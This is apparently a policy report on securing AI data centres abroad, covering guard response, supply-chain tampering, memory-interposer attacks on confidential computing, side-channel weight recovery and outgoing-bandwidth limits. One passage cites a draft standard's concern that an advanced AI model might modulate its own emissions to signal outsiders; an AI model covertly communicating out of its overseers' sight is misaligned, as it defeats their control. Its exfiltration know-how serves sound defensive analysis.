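The draft is less specific about builders. Its facility section describes the finished enclosure and refers companies to an "applicable subset" of ICD 705 for the rest. It doesn't specify who may do the construction work or how building materials should be transported. A company that read it narrowly could put a shielded, alarmed room inside a building whose construction it had never monitored.

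The draft also takes its alarm response times from the SCIF rules, which require guards to arrive within 15 minutes if the sensitive material is in approved safes and within 5 minutes if it is in the open. A running server seems closer to the second case, because its weights are in use all day. The guards have to arrive before the intruder finishes. If a wall holds for five minutes after the first sensor goes off, and the intruder then needs three minutes to pull out a drive, the guards have eight minutes. If the intruder gets in with a stolen badge and sets off no alarm until he touches the rack, the guards have three minutes.

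An American military base has its own troops to respond to an alarm. Stargate UAE's partners have not named a guard force, so the armed responders there would presumably be Emirati. They would help against outsiders, but an intruder sent by the Emirati government would be working for the same employer as the guards.

The SCIF rules partly address this problem. They limit the response force to what a written agreement permits, and a cleared person then comes, normally within an hour, to search the room and reset the alarm. An operator in Abu Dhabi could ask for a similar arrangement, with Emirati police holding the perimeter while the operator's own staff search the hall. American guards would probably need the host's permission to carry weapons, but unarmed staff could still erase the keys that decrypt the stored weights, much as the embassy staff in Tehran burned documents.

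### From one room to ten square miles

A SCIF can be a single room. The whole American embassy site in Moscow covered about 10 acres, and the planned campus in Abu Dhabi covers 6,400 acres. Some security measures scale to larger sites much better than others.

Monitoring the construction workers would require a large staff. The partners have not published the size of the construction workforce, but if it were 5,000, the operator would need 1,500 people to watch them at the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, or between 125 and 250 at the ratio the Americans used in Moscow, which failed. Under the SCIF rules, the watchers would also need top-secret clearances and knowledge of construction.

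Random buying also works less well on a large site. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of the items on local shelves. A small SCIF that uses 100 items has about a 37% chance of getting no altered ones, while a data hall that uses 5,000 should expect about 50. The attacker still can't choose where they end up, which may make many of them useless, but with that many on site, at least one is more likely to be somewhere useful to him.

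The size of the campus also slows the guards' response. If the campus were square, its corners would be about 2.2 miles from the centre. A patrol car averaging 30 miles per hour would take four and a half minutes to drive from the centre to a corner, which leaves 30 seconds of a five-minute response for someone to notice the alarm and for the guards to reach the car. The campus would therefore need several guard posts, each staffed day and night.

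Fences and sensors scale better. Doubling the area of a square site lengthens its fence by only about 41%, and software can monitor thousands of cameras and door sensors, although someone still has to check the alarms. Once a company has a good design for a shielded hall, it can also build more of them at roughly the same cost each.

An operator could save effort by applying SCIF rules to only part of the site. It could reserve cleared builders and escorted materials for the halls that hold model weights, and rely on ordinary industrial security elsewhere, such as for car parks and solar panels. This would leave transformers and chillers more exposed to sabotage, but a thief couldn't copy the weights from that equipment.

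An operator can also design the site so that fewer people need to enter. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe an exercise in designing an AI data centre to withstand a state attacker. They settled on custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what enters the building, and as few people on site as possible. The result resembles a sealed factory that can tolerate delays and interruptions. This design could suit some research or training, but not a site that sells computing power to customers all day.

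### Shared buildings and routine maintenance

Once a site is running, most people who enter have a good reason to be there. EPI's *Physical Security*, a guide to running data centres, divides them into employees, permanent contractors such as cleaners and guards, vendors and suppliers, customers, and visitors. It recommends separate access rules for each group. A cleaner may need access to every corridor but no server racks, while a cooling engineer may need access to one machine room for an afternoon. Even good vetting of these people is of limited use if the building also admits other companies' staff.

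In colocation, several companies rent space for their servers in one building run by a landlord. Shah and Feldman (2026) report in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide, but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American company could train a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant without knowing it, because landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are. Vacancies are near zero, so tenants have little choice about where they rent.

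Shah and Feldman also note that staff swap servers constantly, and that short-term local contractors often do the work. Someone with regular access could get past keycards and cameras to plant a device or replace a part with an altered one. The article describes what a neighbour or contractor could do, but gives no case of one stealing model weights. Still, they have the opportunity, especially where landlords buy their security equipment piecemeal. The Security Industry Association found that some shared sites install "reader farms", clusters of card readers at one door, because the systems are incompatible.

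Stargate UAE's first buildings may avoid much of this if each has a single operator. A single tenant can keep one list of who may enter, use one badge system and treat any stranger as suspicious. No other company's technicians work on the other side of a wire cage. Shah and Feldman recommend that companies with frontier AI systems at least know who their neighbours are, which is much easier for a company that doesn't share its building.

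Even with a single tenant, Khazna, as the landlord, will know where the cables run and which doors have weak locks, and may keep the right to send in its own maintenance staff. The wider campus will also have several users. If their buildings share power, cooling or fire protection, a technician working for one company may have a reason to visit equipment that serves another. Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of such shared systems as an open question.

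Repairs are harder to control than planned visits. If a cooling pump fails at night, the operator may have to choose between admitting an unfamiliar contractor and letting the chips shut down. Keeping spare pumps and trained staff on site avoids that choice. The operator can also leave some failed servers off until a planned visit, which reduces computing power but means fewer strangers enter the hall.

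Failed parts need as much care as new ones. A broken drive may still hold weights or research code, and a manufacturer may want a faulty accelerator back before it honours the warranty. Encryption protects the data on a drive only as long as nobody gets the key, so the safest rule is to destroy storage devices on site in front of two witnesses. The operator also needs to record the serial numbers of accelerators, because a chip that a recycler reports as scrap may still work well enough to sell.

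## Tampering with equipment before it is installed

An attacker can alter equipment before it reaches even a well-guarded site. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 security experts, lists this among the threats that the industry neglects. The threat it describes covers cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers. Some of the risk exists wherever the data centre is built, because every operator buys from much the same factories. Building abroad adds to the risk because the equipment also passes through ports, warehouses and repair shops where the host state or its contractors handle it.

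### A server, a transformer and a cooling controller

Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and contract manufacturers in several countries mount them on boards and build the servers. Each server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small chip that works even when the rest of the server is off. It monitors temperature and power and lets technicians restart the server remotely. It can also read the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine before the operating system loads. An intruder who controls the BMC therefore operates at a lower level than most of the software meant to detect intrusions.

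A large transformer is mostly copper, steel and oil, which can't run malicious code. The risk lies mainly in the electronics attached to it, such as the monitoring unit and the relays that disconnect it when there is a fault. A hidden modem in one of these might let someone in another country cut the power. A saboteur at the factory could also weaken the insulation so that the transformer fails early, which would look like poor workmanship.

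A data centre's cooling controller is a small industrial computer that sets pump speeds and opens valves. Factories mass-produce these controllers and distributors stock them. A local firm typically wires the controller into a cabinet, and a contractor then writes the program that runs on it. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, corrupted Siemens controllers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant so that they ran centrifuges at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. A similar attack on a data centre would probably do less damage, because accelerators have their own temperature sensors and shut down when they overheat, but the site would still be offline.

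| Stage | Server | Transformer | Cooling controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Alter the BMC or its firmware | Hide a modem, or weaken the insulation | Alter the firmware |
| Assembly | Add a part to the board | Fit altered relays | Load a malicious program |
| Port and customs | Open the crate and replace a board | Alter the electronics, which may travel separately | Swap it for a prepared copy |
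| Storage | The same, with more time | The same, with more time | The same, with more time |
| Installation and repair | Fit an altered spare | Add a remote connection "for maintenance" | Change the program from a laptop |

Equipment for a site in Texas and a site in Abu Dhabi faces the same risks at the factory, but the foreign site faces more risk after that. Its servers must pass through the host country's customs service, and may wait for weeks in a local warehouse if the data halls aren't ready. The builder may buy transformers and chillers from its usual suppliers. Stargate UAE's partners have not named the makers of its power and cooling equipment, and Khazna may well have chosen them. Local firms will probably do many of the repairs. Shah and Feldman consider tampering much easier overseas, where American oversight is weaker.

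An attacker at the port also has a better idea of where equipment is going than one at the factory. A customs officer can read the destination on the crate, while an assembly-line worker may not know which customer will get a particular board, so he has to alter many in the hope that one reaches the target.

### The Gladstone investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a year-long investigation by the pair's consultancy, Gladstone AI. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, people who had run state hacking campaigns, and executives from AI labs and data-centre builders. In November 2024, they and a group of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals visited a data centre that housed AI clusters for a large cloud company. The visitors asked who made the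 fire alarms and which company had constructed the building.

The authors blacked out many passages before publication and randomised the length of the gaps, so that nobody could guess the missing words. The redactions cover most of what an attacker could do through a BMC, as well as several of the proposed remedies.

Data centres depend heavily on a few suppliers. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, reportedly makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controller (BMC) chips, and they appear in every server of Nvidia's DGX line. Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems put the BMC on a replaceable module, but many operators still use ASPEED's chips there. A flaw or hidden function in ASPEED's chips could therefore affect most of the industry. Harris and Harris expect China to try to infiltrate ASPEED, but offer no public evidence that it has succeeded. They also worry about ASPEED's newer chips, which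 use processor cores based on the open RISC-V design and have had little outside security review.

They report that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that someone could use as back doors. They think controllers for power and cooling, which come from a wider range of suppliers, get too little attention. China could also do harm without altering the equipment. If it wanted generators and transformers for its own AI projects, it could delay shipments to American customers, who would probably blame the delays on high demand.

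The evidence for these findings is very uneven. Outsiders can check a figure such as ASPEED's market share. The passage on BMC attacks relies on private communication with one named person, Seth Demsey, and its details are redacted. Unnamed sources described ways to tamper with components for surveillance or sabotage, but the explanation of why these are so hard to counter is also redacted. An unnamed former intelligence official made the most sweeping claim, that the only guaranteed defence is to control everything from the mine to the installation of each part. He was applying the standard for weapons of mass destruction, which no commercial data centre could meet. The source given for the claim that back-door electronics have already been found in Chinese-made transformers is a CBN News story.

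People with this kind of experience can rarely speak openly, so the secrecy is understandable. But the authors also argue for a government-backed superintelligence project and for moving supply chains to the United States, and readers can't check whether the hidden evidence supports such a large programme.

### Confirmed and disputed cases

States have altered equipment on its way to a customer. In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) found Soviet implants in 16 IBM typewriters from the American missions in Moscow and Leningrad. The implants picked up what staff typed and sent it out by radio, and the earliest had been in use since 1976. The Soviets had probably fitted them while the typewriters were passing through customs. The NSA found the implants only after shipping the equipment home and X-raying it.

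The United States has done much the same. A 2010 NSA document, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, describes staff intercepting servers and routers in transit, fitting implants, and sending the repacked boxes on to the buyers. Israel went further and used front companies to sell Hezbollah thousands of pagers that had explosives hidden in their batteries. It blew them up in September 2024. Hezbollah had reportedly put some of the pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm.

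The evidence for the best-known allegation about servers is much weaker. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to motherboards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the chips could communicate with the BMC. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by its story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

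Evidence about Chinese power equipment is also thin. In 2019 federal officials diverted a Chinese-made transformer from the port of Houston to Sandia National Laboratories, but they did not publish the findings. In 2025 unnamed sources told reporters that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. Such a device could be a back door or a maintenance feature missing from the manual.

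In 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described a real case of malware in a server's management chip, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's equivalent of a BMC. The malware wiped disks and blocked firmware updates while making them appear to install. The firm could not establish how the malware had got there.

In the typewriter, router and pager cases, the attacker knew who would receive the equipment. Those cases seem a better guide to the risk at a foreign data centre than the Supermicro story, and they suggest that tampering at the port is a greater concern than tampering at the factory. However, a successful attack at a factory might never have come to light.

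### How much an inspection can find

An operator can take some of the equipment apart on arrival, X-ray the boards and compare them with a trusted sample. If it inspects a randomly chosen fraction f of the units, and inspecting an altered unit reveals the alteration with probability d, then each altered unit has a probability fd of being caught. If the attacker has altered k units, the probability of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − fd)^k.

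| Share inspected (f) | Chance that an inspection catches an alteration (d) | 1 altered unit | 10 altered units | 50 altered units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Random inspection works well against an attacker who alters a whole batch, because finding one altered unit is enough to put the rest under suspicion. But it is nearly useless against a customs service that alters one chosen server. If the inspection method detected only 20% of altered machines, an operator that inspected every machine would still have only a 20% chance of finding that server.

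The formula also overstates the chance of detection because it treats inspections as independent, when an attacker would probably alter all 50 units in the same way. If the method can't detect that alteration, it will miss it in every unit it inspects. Suppose "20%" means a one-in-five chance that the method works on this alteration at all. A 5% sample then finds something about 18% of the time, rather than 39%.

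Inspection is slow as well. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could power very roughly 20,000 servers, assuming 18 servers to a rack, about 140 kilowatts per rack, and some power set aside for cooling. A 5% sample would be 1,000 servers. If one engineer needed two days to inspect each server, a team of ten would take 200 working days to inspect the sample. Inspecting every server in that time would take 200 engineers.

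Transformers are easier to check. A site has few enough large ones that engineers can examine the electronics on every unit, so the difficulty is knowing what to look for.

### Defences and the time they cost

An operator's most direct defence is to buy from suppliers it trusts. It can ask who made each BMC and who wrote its firmware, and reject parts from manufacturers that a hostile state could pressure. Harris and Harris want a simple American-made BMC that fits existing servers and can be audited by outsiders. But they expect the wider move of supply chains to the United States or its allies to take years. Many critical components already have multi-year waits, so an operator that rejects a transformer on suspicion may lose its place in the queue and delay the whole data centre.

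Equipment from a good factory can still be altered on its way to the site. A chain of custody records who held each item from the factory to the rack, backed by seals, serial numbers and photographs taken at both ends. Customs is the weak point because officials may open the crates. A company is unlikely to follow the SCIF rules and reject a rack worth millions of dollars because an official opened its crate. It could instead set aside every opened crate for a full inspection, which would cause a delay of days rather than months. Better still, it could get the host to agree in advance that customs will open crates only when the operator's staff are present.

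Signed firmware protects against altered software. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and a chip in the server checks the signature before running the code. A customs officer without the key can't install his own version unless he finds a flaw in the check. Using signed firmware adds almost no delay if the server already supports it, but a server designed without it may have to wait for the next product generation. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer signed the code, but not that the code is harmless. In 2020 Russian hackers inserted malicious code into network software from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and customers' machines accepted the update as genuine. A signature also doesn't reveal an extra chip on the board.

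Buying the same type of equipment from more than one supplier helps protect a site against sabotage but can make theft easier. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of having shipped altered equipment, independently of the other. If the site can run on either supplier's pumps, the chance of losing both to tampering is 0.25%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. But a thief may need only one altered server, and the chance that at least one of two server suppliers has shipped altered equipment is almost 10%. An operator should therefore want several suppliers for pumps and transformers, and perhaps only one, very carefully checked, for the servers that hold the model weights. The operator would also have to test every extra design and stock spares for it.

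### American rules on Chinese equipment

The US Commerce Department drafted a measure to restrict sales of Chinese equipment for data centres in the United States, but the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026, before a planned April summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) and The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* both carry the news from Reuters, which relied on unnamed sources. Shah and Feldman, one of whom used to work at the Commerce Department, attribute the decision to a wish not to antagonise Beijing after a dispute over rare earths. Sherman's *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (2026) discusses a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had also just pushed out two key officials from the Commerce office that deals with such technology.

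The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a "Covered List" of companies and equipment that the government considers a security threat. A listed company could not get its own new devices approved, but other manufacturers could still use its components in theirs. In July 2026, the FCC adopted an order that closes this loophole for "logic-bearing" hardware. It has also added foreign-made routers and power inverters to the list, as the law firm Lerman Senter explains in *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*.

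Optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light, connect the machines of an AI cluster. In August, Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) described plans to bar imports of new Chinese models, for fear that they could steal data, carry malware or disrupt service. But the Federal Communications Commission's final equipment rules left transceivers out, according to Lee and Cheng's *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (2026) and Kwon's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (2026). Kwon cites an estimate that Chinese companies shipped about two thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025, which would make them very hard to replace quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* reports that Microsoft has lobbied against a ban and that an industry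 group warned one could halt data-centre construction. The government may still impose a separate import ban.

A senior US Army official raised a similar objection when members of Congress proposed limits on Chinese-sourced equipment in defence data centres, saying that American industry did not yet make some of the necessary parts (Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push*, 2026).

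On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on power equipment, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*. It covers transformers, large and backup generators, and industrial controllers used in the high-voltage grid. The order says such equipment "might" contain digital back doors, but cites no actual case.

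The order covers only some foreign equipment. The energy secretary must first determine that an item, or a critical part or service that goes with it, comes from a supplier tied to a "Covered Foreign Entity", such as a country under an American arms embargo, and that the purchase poses an unacceptable risk. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that industry groups support the aim but object that the order restricts equipment by geography rather than by function and capability. Their objection has merit, because a Chinese steel tank is much less dangerous than a Chinese relay with a network connection.

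The government can also impose conditions on equipment already in place, and may require owners to isolate or remove it, the law firm Pillsbury warns. The Energy Department took comments on this until 9 October, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026). The department's rules are due by 24 December 2026.

These measures protect data centres and power grids inside the United States. They would probably not stop a contractor in Abu Dhabi from buying a Chinese transformer or transceiver, and might even lower the price there if Chinese manufacturers lost American customers. IAPS suggests that the US government could use the licences it grants for chip exports to discourage Chinese components in data centres abroad. A licence condition would have to be in place before the builder ordered its power and cooling equipment, so it would come too late for the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi.

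## What someone with physical access can extract from running machines

An accelerator can only compute with decrypted weights, so both the weights and the key that decrypts them are briefly inside the server. Chip makers partly address this with confidential computing, a set of hardware features that encrypt or isolate data to keep the machine's owner from reading it. These features work well against a dishonest administrator, but much less well against someone who can open the server and tamper with its hardware.

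### Confidential computing step by step

Suppose OpenAI wants to run a model on servers in Abu Dhabi without letting the technicians there read the weights. It encrypts the weights before sending them and keeps the key in the United States. Before releasing the key, it needs evidence that the receiving machine is genuine and will keep the key secret.

That evidence depends on a secret, called the root of trust, that the manufacturer puts into each processor at the factory. OpenAI has to trust the manufacturer not to share it. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), points out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid credentials to a fake machine. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so this should worry an Emirati customer more than an American developer. The secret can also leak. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes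 how researchers extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. An attacker could use it to make an outdated and vulnerable machine look fully updated.

The next step is attestation, in which the processor reports what software it has loaded. It computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key traceable to the manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The report includes a number that OpenAI has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The accelerator produces a similar report. For this step, OpenAI has to trust that the signing keys have never left the chips.

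If both reports are in order, OpenAI's key server sends the decryption key. OpenAI now depends mainly on its own staff, who decide which software may receive the key. Attestation can confirm that a machine runs the approved version, but that version may still have flaws.

The machine then decrypts the weights in isolated memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell, the generation of accelerators Nvidia is supplying to Stargate UAE. The server's main processor encrypts its memory with keys the host's operating system never holds. The hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the accelerators, and among the accelerators themselves. OpenAI has to trust the design of the hardware and everyone who can touch the circuit board.

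### Attacks with equipment costing less than $1,000

In the autumn of 2025, academics published three attacks on that last assumption. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and can monitor or redirect the data passing through.

| Attack | Researchers | Equipment cost | Memory type | What they broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | About $50 | DDR4 | Memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
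| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, including an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private researcher | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation keys from Intel SGX and TDX, and signing keys from AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the manufacturers' names for their confidential computing features. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the range of costs for the first two attacks. KU Leuven says its Battering RAM module costs less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally while the server starts up and attacks only later, so it passes the start-up checks (The Hacker News, 2025). Earlier work had put the cost of tapping server memory at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues tapped it in *TEE.fail* (2026) with second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy.

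Battering RAM and TEE.fail both exploit a weakness that *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces to the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer who can't read it directly can still recognise repetitions and gradually work out what some of them mean. Intel's earlier memory encryption for personal computers varied the encryption each time, but protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this variation when it extended the feature to a terabyte of memory for servers.

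The attestation keys are probably the most valuable data the interposer captures, because an attacker can use one to sign a report that makes an ordinary machine look like a protected one. Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's Nvidia report as their own and passed Nvidia's checks while running a chatbot interface with no protection. If OpenAI's key server accepted such a forgery, it would send the attacker the decryption key, which would unlock any encrypted copy of the weights that the host had taken from a disk or a cable.

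The attacker might not have to touch a machine in Abu Dhabi, because a key from any trusted processor of the same type could be enough. OpenAI could prevent that by accepting reports only from processors on its own list. Chuang and colleagues recommend both such lists and checks on a processor's location. Intel likewise says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control.

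A list is less useful when the attacker works at the listed site, because a technician could extract the key from a listed processor during a repair. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes, while a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts it at three minutes. An intruder might not finish before guards arrived, but a technician replacing a memory module could take hours. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which might require help from an administrator.

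Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on the two earlier attacks. AMD plans no firmware updates, and Intel cannot fix its memory encryption with a software patch. When The Hacker News (2025) covered TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory.

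The manufacturers' reply is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in Virginia, because the bank trusts the cloud company to guard the building and mainly wants protection from malicious software and nosy administrators. A company that runs its models abroad may not be able to trust the people guarding the building, so confidential computing does not cover the threat that matters most to it, which is physical attack.

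### What newer chips have changed

Newer memory has not solved the problem. The WireTap researchers suggested faster memory connections as a possible defence, according to SecurityWeek, but within weeks the TEE.fail attack succeeded against faster DDR5 memory. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's recent Zen 5 processors hide the encrypted text from malicious software on the host, but a device on the memory connection can still capture it. A proper fix needs a redesigned encryption engine inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for one as unrealistic.

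Nvidia has made more progress with its accelerators. The H100, from the generation before Blackwell, encrypted neither its memory nor its direct links to other accelerators. Blackwell encrypts the links, but researchers disagree about the memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements, though the team could not rent a Blackwell system in confidential mode to test it. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as unencrypted in memory, protected instead by rules about which programs may access them, because encryption would slow down every calculation. *CloakLM* is probably right, because it is more recent and gives a technical reason.

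Physical access to an accelerator may matter less than it seems. The accelerator's memory sits in the same sealed package as its processing cores, so there is no slot for an interposer, a device that reads data passing between the two. The memory also loses its contents when the power goes off, so a stolen accelerator would yield no weights. Reading the memory while the accelerator is running would probably take a well-equipped laboratory, which a state could have but a dishonest technician would not.

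Attestation on Blackwell systems is also incomplete. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined the B300, in which groups of accelerators connect through switches that the host manages. The customer can verify the processor and the accelerators, but not the program that controls the switches or the routes it sets up, so the customer must still trust whoever administers the host.

The GB300 systems for Stargate UAE combine Blackwell accelerators with Nvidia's Grace processors, which none of the three attacks targeted. The partners have not announced whether the site will use confidential computing.

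### The IAPS study and its neglected threats

In their IAPS study, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich looked for threats that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's resources, and fall between the responsibilities of several vendors. Besides tampering with equipment before installation, they identified side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the signals that hardware gives off, and the theft of model weights by an attacker already inside the network. They think today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against side channels, and that secret chip designs make this hard for outsiders to check.

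The study recommends setting a security standard for AI data centres, publicly funding research on defences, sharing information about incidents, and moving the supply of key components out of China. Companies have little obligation to share such information. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had acted alone.

Work on standards has since begun. The agenda for a July workshop held by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included a framework from the government's AI standards centre, a RAND standard for SL3, and an "AI705" overlay from the SL5 Task Force. The overlay adapts the SCIF rules to AI data centres and covers emanations.

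### Emanations and shielding

Every calculation on a chip moves electric charge, and the amount depends partly on the numbers involved. This movement changes how much power the chip draws and produces faint radio waves. An attacker can record these signals over many calculations, predict what they would look like for each possible value of a secret, and keep the value that fits best. Researchers have used this method against encryption keys since the 1990s, and more recently against neural networks.

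Neural networks are much harder to read this way than encryption keys. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Recovering a key for AES, the most common encryption method, took fewer than ten recordings. Making a rough but working copy of an eight-layer image classifier took 5,000, and copying one with 11 layers took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which is tiny by modern standards, 200,000 were not enough. With a realistic amount of noise, even the first layer took more than ten million.

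The difficulty of recovering a model's weights grows exponentially with the number of layers. Data varies less as it passes through a network, so deeper layers give the attacker less to compare. Rounding also hides differences between similar weights. An exact copy would need far more recordings, but a rough copy would usually be enough for a thief.

Experiments on real hardware suggest much the same. An attack called BarraCUDA recovered weights from a small Nvidia device, but it took about 15 million recordings over 10 days with a probe close to the chip, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues picked up signals from a consumer graphics card from a metre away, through glass, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. They could count the words or word fragments the model produced. Finding a single weight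 was much harder, and for that they used two million recordings and assumed they already knew the seven weights next to it. They described the long-range attack as not yet practical.

These results come from public research on small chips, and the attacker assumed in the SL5 standard is years ahead of public research. But they suggest that the keys need the most protection from emanations, because a key of a few dozen bytes can unlock terabytes of weights and leaks far more readily than the weights do. A company that fine-tunes a public model may also be more exposed than OpenAI, because Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief would need only the small set of weights the company changed.

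A continuous metal enclosure reduces emanations by reflecting and absorbing radio waves. Signals can still escape through gaps and along ordinary metal cables, so builders seal the doors and filter the power lines. The shielded racks in the SL5 draft must weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. In open space, an eavesdropper one metre from the source would have to move about 100 kilometres away for the signal to weaken that much. According to the draft, shielding also guards against the possibility that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its own emissions to communicate with someone outside.

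Metal shielding does not stop someone who can open the rack and place a probe next to the chip. Horvath and colleagues expect it to work against attackers at a distance, but not against one with free access to the machine.

### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

An attacker who gets past these protections still has to remove the weights. IAPS considers weights unusually easy to defend at this stage because a terabyte is too much to memorise or read out over the phone. The proposed hardware cap on outgoing data relies on their size. Sending S terabytes at B bits per second takes 8 × 10¹² × S / B seconds, so one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

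Compressing the weights from 16 bits each to 4 would cut the thief's transfer time to about 23 days, usually with some loss of quality. But if legitimate traffic took up 90% of a one-megabit-per-second connection, sending the uncompressed terabyte would take about two and a half years.

How low the limit can go depends on what the site does. One megabit per second can carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text per second, or about 400 answers at once if each appears at 50 words per second. That might be enough for an isolated research cluster, but a site that serves a whole country would need hundreds or thousands of times more, even without video. A commercial site on the scale of Stargate UAE could hardly operate under a limit low enough to slow a thief down for months. Thiergart and colleagues do not set an exact figure, but they suggest sending out less data, such as by removing a model's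 intermediate reasoning from its answers.

The limit on outgoing data also has to cover every connection out of the data centre. IAPS warns that thieves may use the separate networks through which technicians manage the machines. If the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on those networks had an unrestricted link out, thieves could use it to bypass a limit on the main connection.

A storage device avoids the limit. A thief who copies a terabyte onto a pocket-sized drive and carries it out in ten minutes moves data at the equivalent of 13 gigabits per second. The operator can block ports, lock racks and search people at the door, but all of these measures depend on control of the site. If the host state's guards do the searching, they can let their colleague through.

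Drives may also enter or leave the site legitimately. Under the draft, weights too large for the limit have to travel between sites on encrypted drives. A model trained in Texas might reach Abu Dhabi in a courier's luggage, passing through Emirati customs. A copied drive is useless without the key, but guards who see approved drives come and go may find it harder to spot an unauthorised one.

### What the SL5 standard requires of chips and weight storage

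The draft places the machines that hold weights in "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building, runs as little software as possible, and has no direct network connection to other enclaves. Every program must pass testing and be digitally signed before it runs, so staff may not write and run code there interactively. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of whom must have the highest clearance. These rules would make it hard to train one model in several countries at once. Updates could be exchanged once a day on physical drives, an idea Thiergart and colleagues call speculative, but that would be difficult between Texas and Abu Dhabi.

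The requirements for chips go beyond the confidential computing that manufacturers now sell. The accelerator should protect itself even if an attacker controls the server around it or physically attacks the chip. The table compares the main requirements with what is available.

| Requirement | Closest product or research | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator controls access to its own memory | Nvidia Blackwell | Isolation depends on the server's main processor |
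| It runs only signed code | Nvidia Blackwell | The check also depends on the main processor |
| It resists or detects physical tampering, and can erase secrets | No suitable accelerator named in the draft | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |
| It blocks harmful sequences of permitted operations | Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design | Current commercial accelerators lack this |
| It encrypts links to other accelerators | Nvidia Blackwell | On the B300, customers can't verify the switch software |
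| Sites connect through two encryptors from different suppliers | Certified commercial encryptors | The NSA's highest grade is only for government and its contractors |

The requirement about sequences deals with attacks in which each step looks harmless. A program might have permission to copy a block of memory, combine numbers and send out a result, and an attacker who controlled the server could chain these operations to send out the weights. Ascend-CC has the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations. Developers could instead combine many operations into larger units and verify each unit in advance. This would not need the manufacturer's help, but it might complicate the developers' software.

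Tamper protection would do the most to counter the attacks described above, but it is the furthest from being commercially available. The draft calls for it to cover every place where readable data exists, including the processing cores. Payment terminals and some devices that store keys already erase their secrets when someone opens them. Doing the same for a large accelerator that needs constant cooling and regular maintenance would be harder, and false alarms could be expensive.

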